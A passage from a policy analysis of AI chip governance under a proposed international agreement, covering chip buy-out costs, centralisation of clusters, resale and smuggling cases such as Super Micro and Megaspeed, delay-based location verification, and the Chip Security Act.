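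The government would normally have to pay for destroying chips too, although it could try to avoid this by arguing that they are a danger to the public. In 1928 the Supreme Court ruled that Virginia did not have to pay owners for the value of cedar trees cut down because they carried a disease that harmed apple orchards. A court might not accept that comparison for a server that runs an ordinary translation service.

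Buying 100,000 chips from willing owners would cost a few billion dollars. MIRI put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or about $31,250 each, while Epoch AI's January 2026 data use an average purchase price of $25,000 for an H100 or H200.

| Purchase | Price per chip | Cost | Computing power removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, MIRI's price | $31,250 | $3.1 billion | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
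| 100,000 H100s, Epoch's price | $25,000 | $2.5 billion | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| 100,000 A100s, Epoch's price | $12,000 | $1.2 billion | 32,000 H100-equivalents |

Epoch's prices are averages that leave out servers and networking, and a used chip could sell for much less. The agreement's ban on large training runs would also cut demand for chips, so a court might have to decide whether to value them at their price before or after the agreement was announced.

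Older chips are poor value at these prices. Removing one H100-equivalent of computing power costs about $38,000 with A100s, and would cost $80,000 with H20s if the government paid their purchase price. A voluntary programme could pay by computing power instead, but in a forced purchase the government would have to pay what the owner lost, however slow the chip was.

Buying the entire stock would cost $500 billion, at $25,000 for each of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. That estimate is probably too high because newer chips deliver more computing power per dollar, but the stock has also grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts spending on chips alone at tens of billions of dollars a quarter. Governments could afford to buy out small holders, but they would be unlikely to compensate every owner if the whole stock were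 destroyed.

### Time to hide chips

Scher and colleagues concede that a staged schedule may give states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centres. They reply that earlier treaties were also limited to what inspectors could detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for instance, left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

The concession matters less than it first appears, because most of the time to hide chips would come before the agreement. Negotiations would probably last for months, and a government or company that planned to cheat could start moving chips as soon as it expected a deal. Requiring every owner to move on the first day would not prevent this, and it would leave inspectors dealing with thousands of small clusters when they should be guarding the largest sites.

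The schedule would do more harm if small holders could trade freely while they waited. A hundred owners with 90 H100s each could sell them to one buyer, who could then use the 9,000 chips to pass the training limit in little more than a day. If Article V's approval rule for transfers applied from the first day, an honest owner could still wait two years for a place in a monitored facility, but any unapproved sale would itself be a violation. Owners who never declared their chips would ignore this rule too, and finding them is a separate task.

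### Room to receive the chips

Finding a large data centre might take days, but Scher and colleagues accept that centralising chips could take longer because countries might have to build more space. The space needed depends on how many chips are in small clusters. In the two illustrative Pareto cases, clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents hold about 3 per cent and 37 per cent of the computing power. If the world stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, that is about 560,000 in the first case and 7.5 million in the second.

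If all of them were H100s and ran at full power, they would need between 0.8 and 10 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. The lower figure is manageable, but the upper one is about twice New York City's average electricity use, and no government could provide that much by day 100.

The real need could be much smaller, partly because many small holders already rent space in shared buildings. If 50 tenants each kept 24 H100s in one building, the draft would count the building as a cluster of 1,200, and inspectors could monitor it without moving the chips. Chips in storage also need little power. A government could seal surplus servers in a warehouse and give their owners time on machines that are already running.

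Article V calls for countries to avoid keeping AI chips alongside ordinary computers, so many existing data centres would be unsuitable as receiving sites unless their operators first separated the equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this separation isn't strictly necessary and that the inconvenience might outweigh the benefit. Dropping the provision, at least for the first two years, would make more room available.

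### The case against physical concentration

Putting chips in fewer places makes them easier to attack, which the drafters partly intend as a deterrent. In the earlier version on If Anyone Builds It, they wrote that centralisation would make the chips easier to "destroy", which they later changed to "disable". But nobody could guarantee that a rival government would attack the sites only in response to a breach.

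Neither version of the treaty requires sites to be far from cities. The drafters argue that governments could probably shut data centres down without much collateral damage and that many already stand near cities. In their appendix, however, Scher and colleagues expect that some large sites may eventually have to move away from populated areas. If so, monitoring large sites in place will cost more than it seems to, once the later moves are included.

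The companies have already created most of this concentration without a treaty. Moving small holdings into the same buildings would add somewhat to the targets. It would also remove a reserve, because a hospital that runs its own servers can keep working when a distant data centre fails.

Concentration could also give governments more power over their own citizens. If an opposition party, a newspaper and a university all depend on chips in the same monitored facility, officials can cut them all off by restricting access to one building. Private companies have some of this power today, but their customers can usually switch to a competitor. Switching to a competitor in the same facility wouldn't help, because the same officials would control access. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some routes to authoritarian rule, though they consider the present course more dangerous.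 A country could reduce the risk by letting owners choose among several operators and giving them the right to challenge any loss of access in court.

A government could also use the facilities to break the agreement. If it decided to build superintelligence, its chips would already be connected in a few large data centres, whereas chips spread over thousands of server rooms would take time to collect. The draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, but a government prepared to break the agreement might ignore that. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the text. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or countries could keep important facilities in a third state that could seize them. Both look hard to negotiate, because the first would give a rival control over a country's data centres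 and the second would give that control to the host.

Much of this cost could be avoided for the smallest clusters, where moving the chips also achieves the least. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit chips with secure remote controls in one to two years if authorities were already tracking them. Clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents have about that long before their deadline. If the retrofit worked, the drug company and the university could keep their servers, and only owners whose chips could not be retrofitted would have to send them away.

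## Resale, repair and scrapped chips

After registering a chip, an owner may sell it, lease it out, pledge it for a loan, send it for repair or throw it away. Any of these can make the register inaccurate. Someone usually keeps a record, such as an invoice or a repair ticket, but in most cases nobody has to send it to an authority.

### The second-hand market

Companies that replace their AI chips can usually sell the old ones. Compute Exchange (2026), a New York trading platform for computing capacity, opened a marketplace for used and refurbished Nvidia chips in July. It reported demand mainly for H100s and A100s, with requests ranging from hundreds of chips to tens of thousands. Buyers can have the chips tested before a sale, and the tester could record their serial numbers at the same time.

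Much of the trade still relies on private quotes and out-of-date price lists, according to *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of the marketplace Stoa. Prices for the same model therefore vary widely. In August 2026 Stoa showed sample prices of $9,490 for an A100 and $25,860 for an H100, which it called illustrative. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), an article by the reseller Standard Mobile Company, put used A100s at $2,800 to $4,500 in April, without giving a source. In *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, James (2026) reported in June that A100 servers in China had tripled in price to as much as $82,000 after the crackdown, or about $10,000 per chip if each server holds eight.

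Standard Mobile Company also claims that big technology companies are clearing out chips barely two years old, and some surely are. But rental prices suggest that owners have good reason to keep old chips running. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures showing that H100 rents have risen 35 per cent since January, and that even the A100, launched in 2020, costs more to rent than it did in January. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, has extended A100 contracts to 2029, according to Centrum.cz's *Chcete pořádně vydělat?* (2026). At CoreWeave's list price of about $2.70 an hour, a fully used A100 earns roughly $1,944 a month, enough to repay Stoa's sample price in five months, before electricity and other costs. An authority that waits for old chips to wear out may therefore wait longer than their usual accounting life of six years.

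### Where the authority loses track

| Event | What may go unrecorded | Who could report it |
|---|---|---|
| Sale through a broker | The new owner, and every owner after that | Seller, broker and buyer, separately |
| End of a lease | Whether the chips went back, stayed or moved on | Lessor and lessee |
| Default on a loan | The lender's seizure and resale of the chips | Lender |
| Insolvency | Who bought each lot | Liquidator |
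| Warranty return | The replacement chip's new serial number | Manufacturer |
| Independent repair | The return to service of a chip listed as dead | Repair shop |
| Data-centre clear-out | Which chips the disposal company resold | Disposal company |

Lenders could be especially useful to a registry, because they often take AI cloud companies' chips as security and lose money if the chips disappear. In August Nvidia announced a partnership with Goldman Sachs, BlackRock and other financiers to fund more than $500 billion of AI infrastructure. In the United States a lender protects its claim by filing a public notice, but the notice can describe the security simply as "all assets". A registry law could require the lender to list serial numbers when it makes the loan, and to report any chips it seizes before selling them.

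A liquidator should have a similar duty. Investors are questioning whether heavily indebted cloud companies can earn enough, so insolvency sales are a realistic possibility. American companies in bankruptcy must give the court a list of their property, and adding serial numbers would take little extra work. The duty matters most when a sale splits one registered cluster into dozens of lots.

When a manufacturer takes back a faulty chip under warranty, it sends a replacement with a different number. If the owner reports only the new chip, the register will contain one chip too many. If the owner reports neither change, the register will list a chip that is no longer there. The manufacturer could prevent both errors by filing the two numbers together. When a data centre is cleared out, the disposal company usually certifies that it has erased or shredded the disks, because that is what its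 clients worry about, but it rarely certifies what became of the processors.

Smuggled chips can't easily go back to Nvidia for repair. In July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen repaired them instead, and that one handled up to 500 a month for roughly $1,400 to $2,800 each. Nvidia argues that diverted servers tend not to last because they get no official support or software updates (Jacobs, *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*). The repair trade and the price of old A100 servers in China suggest that diverted servers last longer than Nvidia implies.

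### Recording both sides of a sale

A seller's report of an ordinary sale would be more reliable if the buyer also had to confirm receiving the chips. The seller would remain responsible for them until the buyer did so. Suppose a university sells 24 H100s to a broker, who resells 16 to a start-up and 8 to a hospital. If the hospital never confirms, the authority knows which eight chips to ask about and that the broker was their last confirmed holder.

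MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, goes further. It would let inspectors watch any transfer and let the technical body demand records of who held the chips in transit. Sales between members would have a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial.

Brokers would also need licences. England and Wales took a similar step against metal theft in 2013, when a new law required scrap dealers to hold a licence, check sellers' identities and stop paying cash. A chip broker could lose its licence for handling unregistered chips, and an online marketplace could refuse any listing without a registered serial number.

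Licensing resellers would be hardest in China. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips under American export controls. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 400 chips in listings for separate cards and 1,200 in listings for servers. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI notes that selling such chips is legal inside China, so only the Chinese government could license the sellers, and it has little reason to do so without an agreement that also benefits China.

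### Super Micro and Megaspeed

Reports from both sides of a sale are of little use if both sides lie. In a March 2026 press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that this happened with servers from Super Micro. It charged a Super Micro co-founder, a manager in the company's Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the indictment, the three had a company in South-East Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A logistics company then repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

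These are allegations, although a contractor in the case has since pleaded guilty, Holloway (2026) reported in October in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in Nvidia chip smuggling case*. The co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, which says the alleged conduct broke its rules and that it is cooperating.

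The paperwork named a buyer and a use, but it evidently did not establish whether the buyer could house the servers. The indictment, as Epoch AI quotes it, alleges that the buyer lacked the capacity to store or use so many. Epoch estimates the order at about 80,000 chips. Even if each drew only an H100's 700 watts, a data centre for them would need about 112 megawatts, counting cooling and other equipment. An authority could have asked to see the buyer's electricity contract. The order was also conspicuously large for the seller. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that the alleged front company supplied 5% of Super Micro's revenue in 2024 and 2025.

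When Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025, the defendants allegedly showed it non-working copies, having prepared thousands of them. Prosecutors say the defendants later set some up again for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed two people moving labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer.

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power, including to Alibaba. Epoch cites a press investigation that found Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly explained the gap. Some of the missing 50,000 could have been in warehouses or in transit, and Epoch's model allows that none may have gone to China. Nvidia's review found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to UA.News' *US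 investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. The American government has confirmed a criminal investigation, but its November statement announced no charges, according to BusinessToday's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed in June. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. Yet Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary went on receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. Blocking one company name does little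 unless the register also shows which companies belong to the same group. With serial numbers, investigators could have started from a list of the 50,000 chips.

Smugglers can also relabel chips. Savov, in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*, describes a network that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels on H100s and H200s with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan". The owner of a Houston company has pleaded guilty in that case. An export form for Sandkyan products would not have alerted anyone searching for Nvidia chips.

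### A limited amnesty

Some honest owners will have no papers either, for example because they bought servers from a start-up that later closed. If declaring their chips could lead to a fine or confiscation, they may not do it, and the authority will have to search for chips that their owners would otherwise have declared.

A limited amnesty could run for the 120 days that MIRI's draft allows for first declarations. Holders would report the chips' serial numbers, location and seller. In return, the government would not punish them for possessing the chips or for missing paperwork, though it could still prosecute fraud and theft. Scher and colleagues do not include an amnesty among the eleven tools they rate, but their storage and purchase programmes could include one.

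The authority could match the serial numbers with manufacturers' records to find each chip's first buyer and see which resellers' chips repeatedly turned up without papers.

The main objection is that an amnesty would reward smugglers and lead them to rush in more chips before it began. The Super Micro case supports the concern about a rush. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* reports that about a fifth of the shipments by value took place in the few weeks before a planned licence rule for South-East Asia. "We need to speed these up before May 13!" the co-founder allegedly wrote. Governments could reduce the rush by excluding any chip the manufacturer sold after the amnesty was announced. They should also offer the amnesty only once, since people who expect another can wait for it.

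Chinese holders would be harder to persuade. They would probably fear losing the chips or exposing their suppliers to American prosecutors more than they feared punishment at home. Beijing could grant its own amnesty and give foreign inspectors only totals, but then the United States could not trace the first buyers. The two governments would have to choose between a complete count and evidence for prosecutions.

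### When a broken chip stops counting

Under Article V of MIRI's draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the coalition's technical body certifies its destruction. Members may not destroy chips without supervision, and the certificate must record a method the technical body has approved. The article also bans salvaging or reselling parts unless the technical body expressly allows it.

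The rule removes an easy way to cheat. Without it, a company with 10,000 H100s could falsely claim that 5 per cent failed each year and have about 1,000 off the register after two years, enough for a forbidden training run. Under the rule, the company would have to present the chips it said had failed.

Counting dead chips until their destruction is certified can also be awkward for honest owners. A laboratory with 20 H100s, five of them dead, has only 15 working chips, below the threshold for a covered cluster. It would still count as having 20 and would have to meet every duty until someone certified the destruction of at least four. Inspectors could limit the delay by visiting licensed depots every quarter and destroying the dead chips held there.

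Salvage matters because a broken machine contains many good parts. If a company scraps 100 eight-chip servers because one chip in each has failed, someone who collects the other 700 chips can assemble 87 sets of eight. A chip that no longer works may also contain usable memory. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported that traders had brought restricted high-bandwidth memory into China on cheap processors from which buyers could detach it. Shredding only the processor would therefore be a poor way to destroy a chip.

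The draft leaves the approved methods to an annex that nobody has written yet. The hardest part will be proving which chip the inspectors are destroying. A dead chip can't sign a message with its secret key, so a cheat could put an expensive chip's number on a worthless one, have the worthless one shredded and keep the expensive one. Inspectors could open a sample of packages and compare the silicon with a known specimen, and question any owner who reports unusually many failures.

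### What to pay for broken chips

Scher and colleagues would let governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, but they don't suggest an amount. It would have to exceed what a repair shop could earn. If half of all repairs succeed (an illustrative rate) and each attempt costs $2,000, a broken H100 is worth:

0.5 × $25,860 − $2,000 ≈ $10,900

Buying 10,000 of these chips would cost about $110 million. A broken A100 would be worth about $2,700 at Stoa's sample price, but only $250 at the top of Standard Mobile Company's range. At $250, hardly anyone would repair it, and the government could pay very little for it. An authority would therefore have to check actual sale prices regularly, and licensed brokers could report them.

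### Is resale too scattered to police?

Nvidia's public statements support the view that the trade is too scattered to control completely. In Savov's article, the company says that millions of controlled GPUs are in service "at businesses, homes, and schools". It also says it scrutinises second-hand sales strictly. In October, according to Infobae, it called the diversion that authorities and journalists had found negligible. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's total for publicly alleged diversion, which equals about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself.

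Scher and colleagues, by contrast, argue that monitoring is practical because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Epoch's list of alleged diversion cases gives this view some support, since a few big buyers account for most of the chips on it. The cases range from six chips carried by a college student to roughly 80,000 in the Super Micro case, and the two largest make up over four fifths of the total. However, neither of those two has been fully proven, and large schemes are probably easier to discover than small ones.

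The two views apply to clusters of different sizes. One Chinese seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At 250 per order, a buyer would need 40 orders to assemble 10,000 chips. An authority that received brokers' reports would have a fair chance of noticing that pattern. A cluster of 1,000 would take four orders, which could pass for ordinary business, and a cluster of 100 would take one.

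The large cases also show that people can notice a purchase and still be unable to establish in time where the chips will end up. American officials were already investigating Megaspeed in 2024. A Chinese broker's order of 2,400 chips was so large that Nvidia had to inspect the installation, yet Epoch counts those chips as smuggled.

A registry should focus on large sales. It could license everyone who sells more than, say, 100 AI chips a year, and require anyone who buys more than 1,000 to prove they have enough space and electricity to run them. Smaller sellers would only have to notify the authority. Going by the stocks that CNAS recorded, the average Chinese listing would be well above the licensing limit.

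## Checking a chip's identity and location from afar

A sales record can show that a company in Malaysia bought 1,000 chips, but not that the chips are still there. The authority could send an inspector or test the chips over the internet. In the most developed remote test, a trusted computer sends each chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and measures how long the answer takes. The answer identifies the chip, and the delay sets an upper limit on its distance from the computer.

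### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its own identity and software state. It uses the secret key and certificate that Nvidia gives its recent chips during manufacture, and works roughly like this:

1. When the chip starts up, it calculates a short code from its firmware, the built-in software that controls it.
2. The authority's computer sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
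3. The chip signs the random number and the firmware code with its secret key and sends them back with the certificate.
4. The authority's computer checks the signature, the certificate and the random number, and compares the firmware code with a list of approved versions.

The random number prevents an owner from replaying an old answer. The firmware code shows whether somebody has altered the software that handles the test.

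Attestation would probably have exposed the non-working copies alleged in the Super Micro case, because the copies would not have returned signed responses when auditors requested them.

### How the delay limits the distance

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to reach the chip and come back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

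Trusted computers at known addresses, called landmark servers, send signals to the chip. If the chip's answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the signal was sent, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. For example, a server in Singapore could test a chip that should be in Johor, just across the Malaysian border.

| Actual place of the chip | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible round trip |
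|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru | 25 km | 0.25 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3.1 ms |
| Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms |
| Beijing | 4,500 km | 45 ms |

An answer within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip is not in any of the three Chinese cities. Real answers take longer than the table suggests, because cables bend and routers add delays. This widens the circle in which the chip could be, so the server should repeat the test and use the fastest answer. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by adding a delay, but can't make it seem closer. Passing the random number from a computer in Johor to a smuggled chip in Shenzhen wouldn't help, because the computer would have to wait at least 26 milliseconds for the signature.

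Radio links carry signals through the air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, which is faster than fibre. A cheat who built such a link could answer from 1,500 km away in 10 milliseconds, so a cautious authority would use that distance. The authority also has to allow for the time the chip takes to sign. If signing always takes 50 milliseconds, the authority can subtract 50 from the response time. If signing takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, the authority can still subtract only 50, and a slow signature could add up to 1,000 km to the limit.

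The test works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of location checks, puts their precision at about 50 miles, which by the formula requires an answer within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time to sign it. That precision looks optimistic unless every data centre has a server close by, though export officers can usually manage with much less.

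Satellite positioning is more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that satellite signals often can't get through data-centre walls and can be faked. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, accepts the delay method's lower precision because the method is harder to fake and still precise enough for export enforcement.

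### Which chips can take the test

In December 2025 TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a location feature based on communication delays with its servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips, as an optional software update, and was looking for ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. The service, called Fleet Intelligence, now works on three generations but includes attestation, its strongest test, on only two, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

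| Generation | Typical chips | Works with Fleet Intelligence | Attestation in the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (2020) | A100 | Not listed | No |
| Hopper (2022) | H100, H200, H20 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell (2024) | B200, GB200 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin (2026) | Rubin | Yes | Yes |

The missing signature for Hopper chips seems to be a limitation of the tool, because the H100 has its own secret key. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of delay-based checks on H100s. Without a signature, the authority has to trust reports from software on a server the owner controls, and a dishonest owner could keep reporting H100s that had left the building.

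Blackwell chips supplied half of the world's AI computing power by mid-2026, so signed answers could in principle cover roughly that share. The other half comes from older Nvidia chips and from chips by other designers, such as Google and Huawei, which the tool does not support. Google keeps most of its TPUs itself, so they worry export officers less. A treaty would still have to cover them, along with Huawei's chips in China.

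### Fleet Intelligence in December 2026

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers. The program has read-only access to data such as chip identity and condition, which it sends to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the tool also uses communication delays to estimate where the chips are.

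Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool was voluntary until the company announced that some specialist cloud companies abroad would have to install it. The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia also promised to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips were still where they should be, CBS News reports.

The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a very small share of the world's stock. Those GPUs are also a poor test of how well it catches smugglers, because customers who choose to install tracking software are the least likely to be hiding anything.

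The new requirement is better targeted. If every chip that Megaspeed imported had been required to respond to location checks, the 50,000 missing from Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites would have stood out within weeks, unless they were installed somewhere permitted. But Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect or exactly how it will verify locations in an audit. It also has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Nvidia could stop supplying a customer, but that would do little about chips already delivered.

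### Chips that do not answer

A chip that is switched off or never connected to the internet does not respond, and the authority cannot tell why. The chip could be in a warehouse in Johor, in a repair shop or running in a Chinese data centre. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method reveals little about chips being shipped or stored before installation. Smugglers often divert chips at that stage.

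Missing answers are useful only if the authority knows which chips should be answering, which is one reason to combine the test with a register. In a country with a million registered chips, 1 per cent might be offline in any given week for ordinary reasons. If smugglers took another 1,000, the number of silent chips would rise from 10,000 to 11,000. That rise would prove little, since one data centre shutting down for maintenance could cause it. But if the register showed that 1,000 of the missing chips belonged to one buyer and had been silent for three months, the authority would have a good reason to visit.

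The test can help keep track of registered chips, but it can't find unregistered ones in the existing stock, because no one would notice that they hadn't responded.

Some honest owners can't take the test. Military and other sensitive data centres may be "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to outside networks. They would need inspections or a trusted landmark server inside the building.

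Attackers with physical access to a chip may also be able to extract its secret key. A computer in Malaysia could then sign answers for a chip in China, and the delay would look normal. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics, which are part of the chip and can't be copied like a key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. Larger tests are needed, because even one false alarm per thousand checks would wrongly flag about a thousand chips if a million were each checked once.

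The test also can't show who is using a chip. Chinese companies rent much of their computing power abroad, and a chip they rent in Malaysia would pass every location check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks are meant to detect smuggling. Rented chips are covered by customer records and the new American restrictions on remote access.

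### The cost compared with inspections

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a comparison of ways to check where exported chips are. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the three researchers who did the work. The comparison covered physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes the delay method. An acceptable method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria.

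The postal inspections that CNAS proposed in 2023 failed on security. So did video inspections, which Avellar and Grunewald also consider vulnerable to staging and AI-generated footage.

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any of them. This comparison is per dollar, so delay-based checks could still miss most smuggled chips. Feldgoise says that delay-based checks have serious limitations, and CSET's *export controls* page recommends adding a small number of physical inspections.

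The delay method needs little equipment. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Rolling out the software update might cost less than $1 million. The H100 demonstration used servers rented from Google, so an authority might not need to install many of its own. These figures leave out the cost of following up alarms, which could be larger because each alarm may require a visit abroad.

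### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would legally require exporters to make checks of this kind. Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced it in May 2025. It covers the high-performance chips and computers in two categories of American export law, 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

The original *Chip Security Act* (Rep. Huizenga's office, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee changed this in March 2026. The revised text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows a year and calls for "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. The verification methods only have to be feasible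 and appropriate on the day the law takes effect.

| | Original text, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for Commerce to impose the duty | 180 days | One year |
| Duty | Location verification | A security mechanism that reveals illegal diversion |
| On-site audits | Not the main method | One accepted option, if "periodic" |

Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. The servers allegedly staged in the Super Micro case support this objection. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations without waiting for Congress to change the text.

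The committee text covers chips that are "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred", which could include some chips already abroad. For example, if a Malaysian company sold its H100s to another Malaysian company after the duty took effect, the law could apply to those chips. It would not apply to chips that stayed with the same owner or to any chip in an American data centre.

Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department about credible evidence of diversion. According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises bills, the Act as introduced would authorise the department to keep a record of each covered chip, including its location and current user. If that power stays in the Act, the department could build a registry of exported chips without another law, but it would need staff. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) expects the Act to require ten more employees at a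 cost of $12 million up to 2031. That might pay for paperwork and licence reviews, but probably not for a large programme of inspections.

The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*, which records no vote by the full House. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) reported in July on the move to attach the chip bill to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures against Chinese access to American technology. According to The Korea Times, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said in November that he would work to keep all three in the final version, but the White House had not endorsed them.

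Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace in December that President Trump would have to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it, because he wants the money it provides. That would help the measure become law only if the negotiators keep it in the bill.

### Objections from industry and Beijing

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In 2025 the association and other trade groups had asked Congress for a full review of the technology before passing any law. CAIS Action Fund replies that supporters cannot meet this demand, because the companies want proof at global scale but oppose the deployment that could provide it. It also quotes Nvidia as saying the software is "technically feasible to develop".

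Representative Foster, the co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff went further in private, where their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview with MIT Technology Review. He says the staff never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

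Nvidia now requires some customers to use a tracking tool, so it is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for its recent chips. It is fairer to call it untested, because nobody has shown publicly how the system performs against a well-funded smuggler who extracts keys or keeps machines offline. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* replies that companies have used similar geolocation methods for years, but those companies were mostly locating customers who had no reason to spend millions of dollars on deception.

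China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors (hidden ways into a computer). Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches and argues that GPUs should have neither. Transformer also describes a commercial worry for Nvidia, that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips and turn to suppliers such as Huawei.

CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill may not be read as requiring features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The software would report an approximate location but not the customer's data or models. Location data would stay with the companies unless they found evidence of diversion. On competition, supporters argue that reliable checks would let the United States sell more chips to countries it now treats as smuggling risks.

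The replies answer the charge that the bill itself demands a backdoor. They are less convincing to a government that distrusts the manufacturer, since a company that can install tracking software can presumably install other software later. Open-source code helps because outsiders can inspect it, but Beijing would still have to trust the closed firmware and secret keys underneath. A treaty could reduce the problem by letting each side run its own landmark servers on the other's territory, though both sides would still rely on keys that the manufacturer had installed.

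### Licences to operate a chip

Infobae points out that the Chip Security Act could reveal that a chip is missing but could not stop it from working. Foster's proposal for 2027 would go further by requiring each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. He has not published a text, so what follows is one way it could work.

The licensing authority would sign a short digital permit that names one chip and gives an expiry date. The chip's firmware would check the signature and, without a valid permit, block connections to other chips. If permits lasted 30 days, a stolen chip could work for at most 30 days after the authority stopped renewing its permit. Expiring permits would remove the biggest weakness of location checks, which is that an owner can escape them by staying offline.

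Foster's plan would also create the kind of control that the Act's supporters have promised to avoid. The licensing authority could shut down chips by declining to renew their permits, which would make the permits a delayed kill switch, whatever their purpose. A fault or cyberattack at the authority could stop hospitals and power companies from using their servers. Longer permits would give engineers more time to repair such a fault, but would give smugglers the same extra time to use the chips. The plan would probably also confirm Beijing's suspicion that location checks were only a first step.

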